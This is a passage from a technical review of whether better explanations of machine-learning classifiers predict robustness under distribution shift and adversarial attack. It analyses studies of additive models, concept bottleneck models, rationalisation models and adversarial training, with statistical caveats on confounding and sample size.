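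Raju measured robustness by estimating how well a simple classifier would perform on each representation, and how far that estimate fell when the images were heavily corrupted. He controlled for the estimate on clean images because better models' estimates could fall further. If more stable representations were more robust, stability would correlate negatively with the drop. The correlation was −0.03 on CIFAR-100, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.27, and +0.26 on CIFAR-10, where the more stable representations lost slightly more. Raju also tested how much a simple classifier's accuracy varied when it had only a random half of the features. Before he controlled for estimated performance, the relationship between this variation and stability differed between data sets. After he did, models with more stable representations gave more consistent results on five of the six data sets.

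### Accuracy, sample size and related models

Even a strong correlation between explanation scores and OOD accuracy can come entirely from ID accuracy. Let r_EI be the correlation between the explanation score and ID accuracy, r_IO the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, and r_EO the correlation between the explanation score and OOD accuracy. The correlation that remains after controlling for ID accuracy is

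r_EO·I = (r_EO − r_EI × r_IO) / √((1 − r_EI²)(1 − r_IO²))

Suppose the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.863, as in the main VisFIS experiment, and the correlation between the explanation score and ID accuracy is 0.5. If the explanation score is related to OOD accuracy only through ID accuracy, the two will still have a correlation of 0.43. An observed correlation of 0.50 would look impressive, but controlling for ID accuracy would reduce it to 0.16. The best "right reasons" metric had a correlation of 0.33 with OOD accuracy on its own, which a correlation of 0.39 with ID accuracy would be enough to explain.

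This kind of confounding is likely among current language models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tested the explanations that 75 models wrote for their own answers. It found that every measure of faithfulness improved with task performance, and with model size within each family. Larger models also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, so a plain comparison would probably show that more faithful models are more robust, even if faithfulness did not contribute to robustness.

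Hesse and colleagues measured *object focus* in 326 models by replacing the background of an image with one from another class and recording how much accuracy fell. Models with better object focus were more accurate on images from other domains, but they were also more accurate on ordinary images. The published correlations don't show whether object focus is related to accuracy on other domains among models with similar ordinary accuracy. The object focus test measures behaviour and needs no explanation method. Hesse and colleagues left explanations out because scores for them depend on the attribution method, and the appropriate method may vary between models.

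Controlling for ID accuracy can also remove part of a real effect, for example if relying on the right objects improves both ID and OOD accuracy. A score that doesn't help predict OOD accuracy once ID accuracy is known is of no use for choosing between models, but the property it measures could still affect OOD accuracy.

Sample size limits what these comparisons can detect. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 with 7 independent networks, 0.58 with 12, and 0.20 with 100. Ying and colleagues give an uncertainty of only 0.002 for their correlation of 0.863, but this seems to reflect the 10,000 random splits rather than the number of networks. For 100 independent networks, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.91. Differences such as that between 0.863 and 0.861 are therefore too small to interpret, though they make a large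 benefit from the explanation scores unlikely.

The networks are not independent, either. The 45 in each of the smaller VisFIS comparisons differ only in random seed and training objective, which would fit nine training methods with five seeds each. If the results of networks in the same group have a correlation of r, and each group has m networks, then n networks carry roughly as much information as

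n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With nine groups of five and r = 0.8, the 45 networks count as about 11. Raju's 170 models come from 36 families, so the same caution applies to his intervals if he computed them by resampling individual models.

Prediction also looks easier than it is when the test models are related to those used for fitting. When Ying and colleagues held out 10 random networks, the 90 used for fitting usually included others with the same training objective. Even with this advantage, the explanation scores did not improve prediction. Holding out whole training methods or families would be a harder test, and closer to what a developer faces when assessing a new kind of model.

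*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared heat maps from more than 100 image networks with human attention and reported a drop in agreement among recent models. Whether plausibility appears to rise with accuracy could therefore depend on whether the sample includes recent networks. No published study seems to have repeated the VisFIS comparison on current vision-language models, so its main result still rests on two architectures from before 2020, both using boxes from an object detector.

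## Tests of classifiers whose explanations are built in

When an explanation computed after training scores poorly, the cause could be either the attribution method or the classifier. Some classifiers avoid this ambiguity because the explanation is part of the computation that produces the output. Testing whether this also makes them more robust requires comparing them with black-box classifiers of similar in-distribution accuracy.

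### Additive models

A generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or *GA2M*, adds up separate functions of single features and of pairs of features:

f(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Anyone can plot these functions and read off what each contributed to a prediction. The plots are faithful in the sense that their values add up exactly to the output. They can still be hard to take in, since 20 features give 190 pair plots, and the features can still be unreliable. In the two-feature example, models A and B are both additive, but A is always wrong after the shift.

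Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built a GA2M from splines, which are curves drawn through adjustable points called knots. On TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular data sets, it ranked 7th of 32 methods on both two-class and multi-class problems, and 11th of 29 on regression (predicting a number). The built-in explanation therefore reduced in-distribution performance only slightly.

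Their test under shift covered only regression. For each of 40 data sets with purely numerical features, they used an evolutionary search to look for a connected region of the data where a simple model trained on the rest predicted badly. That region became the OOD test set. This is a covariate shift, and the study did not test shortcuts. The only model used for comparison was LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

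The scores below are R², which is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Data set | GA2M, ID | LightGBM, ID | GA2M, OOD | LightGBM, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 22 compared | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| treasury | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.28 |
| Laptop-Prices | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.01 | −2.36 |
| concrete-compressive-strength | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
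| kin8nm | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Bias-correction | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| cpu-small (excluded) | 0.98 | 0.98 | −231.8 | −5.5 |

Across the 22 data sets in Dimitriadis and colleagues' comparison, the GA2M's R² fell by an average of 0.25 less than LightGBM's (95% interval 0.05 to 0.49). It fell by less on 18 of them, and the median advantage was 0.12. Two data sets, treasury and Laptop-Prices, account for more than 60% of the total advantage.

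On the other 18 data sets, both models did very badly OOD, both did very well OOD, or neither had learned the ID data. Leaving these out hides the GA2M's worst failures, though it is defensible to exclude a data set on which both models are useless. On cpu-small and the related cpu-act, the GA2M's R² fell to −232 and −111, while LightGBM's stayed near −6. Over all 40 data sets, the GA2M lost less performance on 24, but the average difference strongly favours LightGBM. This is probably because trees build their predictions from values in the training data, so they rarely predict far outside the range of those values, while products of splines can.

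Dimitriadis and colleagues credit additivity and smoothness for the GA2M's advantage. The argument for additivity is that each term needs data on only one or two features. Suppose the training data include old smokers, overweight smokers and people who are both old and overweight, but nobody who is all three. The GA2M has data for every one of its terms and can make predictions for the missing group by adding them up, provided that no effect depends on all three features. The GA2M's poor ID score on kin8nm suggests that such effects matter there, and it also did worse than LightGBM there after the shift.

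The case for smoothness is weaker. The training objective includes a penalty on rough curves, but Dimitriadis and colleagues set its weight to zero, so any smoothness comes from how the splines connect their knots. Some of the fitted curves bend sharply where there are no data. The study includes neither an additive step-function model nor a smooth non-additive model, so it can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of additivity.

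### Models that select words first

A *select-then-predict* model for text has two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some words or sentences, and a predictor sees only those. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the advantage as "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words cannot contribute to the prediction. This is true of the predictor, but an unselected word can still affect which other words the selector picks, and the explanation doesn't show that.

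Such a model might resist distracting text, since the selector can leave it out. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by inserting a sentence into the inputs for five tasks. Random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's score by only about one or two points. The strongest attack used sentences that resembled the task's own text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance. The table shows scores before and after this attack for an ordinary BERT, which reads the full text, and for two select-then-predict models built from BERT.

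| Task | Ordinary BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (yes/no questions) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

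The select-then-predict models' scores fell less under attack than the ordinary BERT's on the first four tasks. However, they started lower on three of those tasks, and their scores after the attack were often no better than BERT's. On MultiRC, all three models finished within a point of each other, and on SQuAD, BERT was still ahead. The beer reviews give the fairest comparison because VIB and BERT both started at 93.8%. After the attack, they were almost 30 points apart.

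The hotel task, where the models judge cleanliness, shows how the selector can fail. When Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% when the adjective was "old" or "new". The selector seems to pick words that usually matter for the task, whatever they describe. The explanation is still faithful, and a reader could see "dirty" in it, but the prediction is wrong.

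Chen and colleagues also trained VIB's selector to pick the sentences that people had marked as relevant. This improved accuracy on unaltered inputs but increased the loss under attack from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER and from 20.6 to 30.0 points on SQuAD. When the distracting sentence came at the start of a FEVER passage, the selector trained on human choices included it 88% of the time, compared with 56% for the selector trained without them. Training the selector to skip random Wikipedia sentences worked better, raising VIB's score under attack on FEVER from 82.6 to 87.0.

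*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) targets the words that a rationalization model selects as its explanation, because earlier work had concentrated on keeping the predictions unchanged. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that select-then-predict models were surprisingly accurate on new domains.

Liu and colleagues argue that the selector can create a shortcut that the data don't contain. Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but suppose the selector happens to pick one from positive reviews and something else from negative ones. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", its accuracy rises, and training reinforces the selector's choice. The information about the review therefore reaches the predictor through that choice. The explanation "." correctly shows what the predictor saw, but not why the review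 is positive.

Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review without regard to accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did badly on new reviews, so it seems more likely to have memorised the training fragments than to have learned a code shared with the selector. Such a code should have worked on new reviews too.

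### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The scores faithfully explain the final step because it has no other input, but this does not guarantee that the score named "black wing" really measures black wings.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained concept bottleneck models to identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts. On ordinary photographs, these models were 76% to 80% accurate, compared with 82.5% for a standard network. Koh and colleagues then pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of place in training and reshuffling the pairs for testing. The standard network was 37% accurate on this test, and the concept models were 50% to 52% accurate. Many species share each concept, so in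 training "black wing" appears against many backgrounds, and the background is a poor guide to it. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on which concepts are used and on the shift.

A bottleneck helps much less when a shift damages the concept scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three concept models on images with noise, blur, missing pixels and other corruptions. All three use the same frozen image encoder, CLIP, so a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's output is a good control. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and on images corrupted at medium severity, the latter averaged over ten corruptions.

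| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |

All four lose between 22 and 25 points on ImageNet, while on birds the linear classifier loses 22 and the concept models lose 27 to 41. The explanations change even more than the predictions. At the highest severity, the top-ranked concept changes in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images on average. The overlap between the top five concepts is also only 0.08 to 0.16, which matters because a change in the top concept alone can be trivial when there are thousands of concepts, some of them probably near-synonyms.

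Zhang and colleagues then kept only the concepts whose scores moved least under corruption and retrained the final layer. This raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.7 to 1.3 points for ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points for birds, while keeping random subsets of the same size never helped. The result is direct evidence that more stable explanations can accompany more robust predictions when the explanation is part of the classifier. The pruned models still did worse than the linear classifier without concepts.

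In addition to corruption, *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists two ways a bottleneck can fail: its final classifier can't handle new combinations of concepts, or its set of concepts leaves out something the task needs.

Concept scores can also carry hidden information about the label. Suppose a network represents an image by two numbers, a and b, and a bottleneck reports a + b as "red" and a − b as "striped". Half the sum of the two scores is a, and half their difference is b, so the final layer can recover the network's full representation of the image, whatever the scores are called. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove more generally that if the network's activations fill only m dimensions, m or more random combinations of them are enough for a final layer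 to reproduce the original linear classifier. In their experiments, random "concepts" did almost as well as the same number of real ones. A pneumonia model built this way could still use the hospital token while its explanation listed only signs of disease.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can be perfectly accurate despite errors in its concept scores. They trained a bottleneck to recognise colours, shapes and textures in one kind of image and used it to classify simple objects in another. The concept scores were 98% accurate on the first kind and 77% on the second. A final layer trained on those scores classified every object correctly, but applying the correct rule for turning concepts into classes to the same scores gave the right class only 21% of the time.

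Some newer designs add a bypass that carries extra information from the image past the concepts, to make up for concepts that nobody labelled. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that a bypass makes correcting the concepts less effective under shift. When an expert corrected every concept on noisy images, a plain bottleneck model became as accurate as on clean ones, because its final layer then received nothing from the image. Models with a bypass stayed less accurate, because the extra information had shifted along with the image. The paper's own design reduces the bypass when the model's concept predictions are uncertain.

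### Models that write a reason

*Self-rationalising* language models write a reason in ordinary words along with the label. In the models tested in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022), the label comes first, so the reason cannot have influenced it, and nothing in the design makes the reason faithful. Learning to write reasons could still change what a model uses to choose the label, and the study tested whether it does.

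Ross and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, small by current standards, with and without human-written reasons. One task was to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. To detect shortcuts, they used HANS and a "hard" subset of test examples in which words tied to one label in training appear with a different label. ("Sleeping", for example, usually went with contradiction.)

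With 1,000 training examples, reasons raised the accuracy of BART-large by 2.0 points on the hard subset and 1.1 points on the full test set. Reasons shuffled between examples lowered the two scores by 2.5 and 0.6 points, so the content of the reasons seems to matter, although the standard errors on the hard subset are about 1 to 1.6 points. With more training data, reasons tended to increase reliance on shortcuts in all the BART and GPT-2 models except BART-large. The T5 models did worse on HANS with reasons at every amount of training data.

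The type of reason also mattered on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Reasons for the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard subset by 2.2 points, while reasons against the other answers lowered it by 3.7. Ross and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally benefited more. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) later used a broader test, in which a model learns to give labels and reasons from a few examples per class and then must give both on data sets it wasn't trained on.

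### What changes along with the explanation

Ross and colleagues compared each model with the same architecture trained on labels alone, but the design of their models does not guarantee faithful explanations. Models with built-in explanations differ from their comparison models in other ways too. The GA2M differs from LightGBM in additivity, smoothness and training method. Chen and colleagues' select-then-predict models contain two BERTs instead of one, and their predictors receive less text. Koh and colleagues' concept models learn from concept labels that the standard network does not receive.

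Better controls would change only the explanation. Koh and colleagues already had a suitable model for birds, a network that learns the concepts as a side task but can bypass them when it predicts the species. It was the most accurate on ordinary photographs, at 84%, but their background results don't include it. If it had matched the bottleneck models there, their robustness would be due to the concept labels. For text, a predictor could receive the selected words plus a random sample of the others, which would weaken the guarantee that unselected words can't affect the prediction while keeping both BERTs. For tables, researchers could add a small unrestricted network to a GA2M and increase its share of the prediction step by step, comparing only versions with the same ID accuracy.

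## Experiments that make classifiers more robust and then examine their explanations

Experiments that change only the training, while keeping the architecture and data fixed, avoid many of the problems of comparing different designs. Most have raised adversarial robustness, because standard methods can reliably do so. They show how explanations change as adversarial robustness increases, but provide much less evidence about robustness under distribution shift. Accuracy on adversarially altered images and accuracy on new kinds of images often don't improve together.

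### How the training methods work

*Adversarial training* replaces each training image with a nearby version that the classifier finds hard. The usual procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the image has moved too far from the original, the procedure pulls it back within a fixed limit. After several such steps (often ten), it updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The whole objective is

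minimise the average of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

where L is the loss, δ is the change to the image and ε is the limit. An *ℓ2* limit applies to the total length of the change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. An *ℓ∞* limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel leaves just as much for the rest.

When ε is small, the worst loss within the limit is approximately

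L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖

where the last term is the length of the input gradient for an ℓ2 limit, and the sum of its absolute values for an ℓ∞ limit. Adversarial training therefore pushes the gradient of the loss towards zero. It also searches the area around each image, so a network can't escape by being flat at the training image and steep right beside it.

An *input-gradient penalty* directly trains a classifier to be more robust by minimising L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖². This requires two backward passes, one to compute the gradient and one to find how the weights affect its size, so the method is also called double backpropagation.

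*Virtual adversarial training* searches, without using the label, for the small input change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the original input, and penalises that movement. For small changes, the penalty grows with the square of the change in the output probabilities, so it favours networks whose probabilities change slowly as the input changes. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, similarly adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the difference between the outputs on the original and changed inputs. A weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

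All three methods act on the loss or the probabilities, while a gradient explanation usually shows the gradient of the class score. In a two-class network, the size of the loss gradient equals the size of the score gradient times 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 without changing the score gradient therefore cuts the loss gradient to a tenth. A small gradient can also change direction quickly, because how fast it turns depends on curvature. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether these methods improve explanations.

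### Clearer gradients

The input gradient of an ordinary image network usually looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like the object in the image, and Etmann and colleagues tried to explain why in 2019. They measured the resemblance by *alignment*,

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's score. They used the input-gradient penalty at various strengths to produce 16 networks for handwritten digits and seven for ImageNet, then estimated how far each network's images were from the nearest change that would flip the prediction.

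On ImageNet, networks with a greater median distance also had a higher median alignment. On the digits, alignment rose at first and then levelled off. Within one ImageNet network, however, an image's alignment had no visible correlation with its distance, so high alignment did not indicate that a particular prediction was hard to flip. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the networks' non-linearity. They suspect that the penalty made the ImageNet networks behave more like linear models, which would strengthen the connection between alignment and distance.

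They also warn against treating alignment as interpretability. In a black-and-white image of a digit, the black pixels have a value of zero, so they add nothing to x · g, even if the network correctly uses the absence of ink there to tell a 3 from an 8. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the alignment.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, examined a different kind of explanation, the *visual counterfactual*. This is the image within a fixed distance of the original that makes the classifier most confident in a chosen class. Faint high-frequency noise is enough to make an ordinary network very confident, whereas the counterfactuals for an adversarially trained network show features of the chosen class.

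The RATIO method applies adversarial training to the usual images and also trains the network to have low confidence near images from outside its classes. On CIFAR-10, one version reached 93.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 70.5% under attack, compared with 96.2% and 0% for ordinary training. Average confidence on outside images fell from 62% to 34%. This drop is relevant to deciding when the network should not classify an image, but it doesn't show that the network would be more accurate on photographs of the same classes from a new source.

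Neither study shows that robust networks have more faithful explanations. Noise does change an ordinary network's prediction, so an explanation that identifies the noise as what would change the prediction is correct. Adversarial training produces a different network, whose correct explanation looks more sensible.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests something closer to faithfulness. It compares the accuracy of networks retrained on the pixels that the gradient ranks highest with that of networks retrained on the pixels it ranks lowest. If the first group is more accurate, the gradient separates informative pixels from uninformative ones. On photographs of house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, the difference in accuracy was roughly 10 to 30 points greater for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Allowing larger attacks during training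 increased the difference further. This is better evidence than the appearance of the explanations, but, as with ROAR, the retrained networks may use pixels that the original did not.

The result may not extend beyond images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews evidence that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data, where the features that survive an attack are not necessarily ones people recognise.

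### Changing the explanations while adversarial accuracy stays put

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) gave an early hint that adversarial robustness and explanation stability can change independently. It trained networks against attacks on their gradient maps, which made the maps much more stable with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) then designed an experiment to separate the two properties in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*

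They tested explanations with an attack that makes small changes to one image so that its explanation resembles a second image's. The score is the squared distance between the two explanations after the attack, and a greater distance counts as better "explanation robustness". To limit computation, they grouped the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters and took 15 images from each, which gave 22,350 ordered pairs.

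They began with TRADES. As α rose from 0 to 10, a small convolutional network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 34.9%, but its explanations became hardly any harder to redirect. The final distance between explanations rose from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), which looks like the expected association, but the distance before the attack also rose, from 10.4 to 18.6. The attack therefore closed 40% of the distance in the ordinary network and 38% in the most robust one.

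Chen and colleagues then looked at the *loss surface*, here the distance to the target explanation plotted against the amount of random noise in the image. On a flat surface, noise barely changes the distance. Adversarial training is known to flatten the corresponding surface for the classification loss, but the surfaces for explanations looked equally flat at every value of α.

To reshape this surface directly, they added a term to adversarial training:

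L(x_adv, y) + λ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖²

Here x_adv is the attacked image, I(x) is the explanation and ζ is random noise. In *SEP-positive*, λ is positive (50,000), which penalises explanations that change when noise is added. In *SEP-negative*, λ is negative (−3,000 for the small network), which favours explanations that change. Curvature measurements confirmed that SEP-positive flattens the surface and SEP-negative sharpens it.

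The main experiments used the gradient multiplied by the input as the explanation. They covered 18 combinations of four architectures and five data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and two sets of small greyscale images). The table shows two of these combinations, and its fifth column is calculated from the third and fourth.

| Data and network | Training | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share of distance closed | Accuracy under attack |
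|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | Ordinary | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% | 35.1% |
| | SEP-positive | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% | 35.3% |
| | SEP-negative | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% | 34.9% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 1.13 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial | 3.12 | 2.35 | 25% | 10.8% |
| | SEP-positive | 1.97 | 1.44 | 27% | 10.8% |
| | SEP-negative | 4.41 | 3.02 | 32% | 10.7% |

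In all 18 combinations, SEP-negative ended with a greater distance than SEP-positive, and for the small network on CIFAR-10 it was six times as great. In 12 of them, the two versions' accuracy under attack differed by less than one percentage point. Results were similar with other explanation methods, with TRADES in place of standard adversarial training, and on ImageNet.

The separation was not always so clear. With the small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, SEP-positive had 86.8% accuracy under attack and SEP-negative had 76.9%. These figures are suspicious because they are higher than the same networks' accuracy on unaltered images (69.9% and 62.8%), and an attack shouldn't raise accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SEP-negative left accuracy under attack unchanged but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 39%.

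A bigger problem is that the score can be low even when explanations are stable. SEP-positive trains explanations to stay the same under noise, which is what stability ordinarily means, yet it gets the lowest score. The paper's conclusion says this version improves explanation robustness, but its tables show the reverse. The score is low because it depends on how far apart the explanations of different images are before the attack. SEP-positive spreads each explanation over many pixels, so any two explanations are already similar. SEP-negative concentrates each explanation on a few pixels, which rarely coincide between images. A network that gave every image the same explanation would score zero, the worst possible result, although its explanations could never change.

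Chen and colleagues' result nevertheless shows that explanation stability and robustness need not change together. Whichever version one calls more stable, the penalty changed the explanations greatly but often changed accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, SEP-positive had much higher accuracy under attack but a much lower explanation score.

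It does not show whether the two properties usually rise together when nobody trains the explanations separately. They do by Chen and colleagues' score, since adversarial training alone gave a greater final distance than ordinary training in all 18 combinations. But when measured by the share of the distance closed, adversarial training made the small network's explanations in the table easier to redirect and the ResNet-18's harder. Measuring how far each explanation moved from its own starting point would be a more direct test.

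### Faithfulness in text classifiers

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) measured faithfulness, which Chen and colleagues did not. The study trained BERT with REGEX, a method that adds two kinds of terms to the usual loss.

The robustness terms are an input-gradient penalty and virtual adversarial training. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so both terms act on the vectors that represent them. The explanation-guided terms use integrated gradients to score each word, then mask the lowest-scoring words (masking 15% to 20% worked best). They train the network's attention to match the scores on both the full and the masked text. The scores come from the network itself, so these terms need no human annotations.

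Li and colleagues used six sets of reviews: two of films, one from Yelp and three of Amazon products. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on that set and two others, without retraining. They explained its predictions with five attribution methods: attention, attention scaled by its gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. They also ranked words at random as a control.

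Their faithfulness scores are normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. The arrows in the table go from ordinary BERT to REGEX. The F1 score measures classification performance on the full text.

| Trained on, tested on | Sufficiency, random words | Sufficiency, DeepLIFT | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients | F1 |
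|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (films), same | .38 → .30 | .42 → .71 | .41 → .49 | .26 → .43 | 90.1 → 89.7 |
| SST, IMDB (films) | .31 → .25 | .32 → .46 | .32 → .40 | .28 → .58 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| Yelp, same | .23 → .35 | .29 → .82 | .25 → .53 | .16 → .23 | 96.9 → 96.1 |
| Yelp, IMDB | .18 → .38 | .25 → .82 | .22 → .61 | .24 → .31 | 88.6 → 86.2 |
| Amazon instruments, same | .16 → .52 | .21 → .82 | .17 → .58 | .29 → .19 | 71.5 → 72.9 |
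| Amazon instruments, Amazon pantry | .22 → .56 | .23 → .81 | .23 → .58 | .29 → .17 | 68.2 → 67.9 |

Sufficiency rose in nearly every comparison, on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. Comprehensiveness usually rose for the film and Yelp classifiers but often fell for the Amazon classifiers, particularly with attention and integrated gradients.

The random control explains part of this. For the classifier trained on instrument reviews, keeping random words gave a sufficiency of 0.16 with ordinary training and 0.52 with REGEX. The REGEX-trained classifier seems to tolerate missing words regardless of which ones are missing, which raises sufficiency and lowers comprehensiveness without any improvement in the explanation. With integrated gradients, the advantage over random words grew only from 0.01 to 0.06. With DeepLIFT it grew from 0.05 to 0.30, so DeepLIFT's ranking of the words does seem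 to have become more faithful.

Explanations also became more stable across training runs. Li and colleagues trained four copies of each classifier from different starting points and compared the top quarter of words by scaled attention. The average overlap between two copies was 0.36 for ordinary BERT and 0.49 for REGEX.

In the ablations, on the SST film reviews, DeepLIFT's sufficiency was 0.42 for ordinary BERT, 0.64 with only the robustness terms, 0.42 with only the explanation-guided terms and 0.71 with both. Its comprehensiveness was 0.25, 0.44, 0.17 and 0.52 respectively. Most of the gain came from the robustness terms, and the explanation-guided terms helped only in combination with them. But Li and colleagues always removed the gradient penalty and virtual adversarial training together, so either could be responsible. The gradient penalty also includes a penalty on the size of the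 weights. Their main results show that training meant to increase adversarial robustness changed the explanations, but not that the classifiers became more robust, because they don't include accuracy under attack.

F1 on unfamiliar reviews fell in nine of the 12 transfers to another data set, with an average drop of 0.6 points across all 12. On familiar reviews, it rose by a similar amount. Differences this small could be noise. Still, sufficiency on unfamiliar reviews more than tripled in some cases without any gain in F1, which counts against using such a score as evidence of robustness under shift.

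### From adversarial perturbations to natural shifts

The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* listed both interpretability and robustness to distribution shift as applications of adversarial robustness. Later work on shortcuts makes the second application look doubtful. The two-feature example shows why. In training, the true feature t and the shortcut s both equal the label y, but s reverses after the shift. The four models below all have a score of 4y in training.

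| Model | Smallest ℓ2 change that can flip a prediction | Smallest ℓ∞ change that can | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4t | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |
| 3t + s | 1.26 | 1 | 100% |
| 2t + 2s | 1.41 | 1 | 50% (a guess) |
| t + 3s | 1.26 | 1 | 0% |

The model that ignores the shortcut is the easiest to fool with an ℓ2 attack, because the attacker can use the whole limit on one feature. If a model uses both features, the attacker has to divide the limit between them. ℓ2 adversarial training would therefore favour 2t + 2s, which has to guess after the shift. An ℓ∞ attack can change both features by the full limit, so ℓ∞ adversarial training would not favour any of the four models. It would favour the shortcut if the shortcut were larger than the true feature. For example, if s were ±2 in training, an attacker would have to change s by 2 to flip the prediction of a model that used only s,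 but would have to change t by only 1 to flip that of a model that used only t.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reached the same conclusions for linear regression and then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. These covered two sizes of ResNet and both kinds of limit, with five attack strengths for each combination.

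Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so they divided each network's OOD accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. On corrupted images, where noise or blur affects both object and background, this ratio was about the same for all networks. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so the lower ratio alone doesn't prove that these networks relied on backgrounds.

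Two further tests changed only the background. In one, Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. A ResNet-50 trained with the strongest ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. For the other test, Waterbirds, they retrained only the final layer. All ten networks trained with ℓ2 attacks, and six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ attacks, had a larger accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one than the ordinary networks did.

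They also tried the reverse experiment, training ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 images with a slight red or green tint that predicted the class. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A shortcut can thus make a classifier look more adversarially robust.

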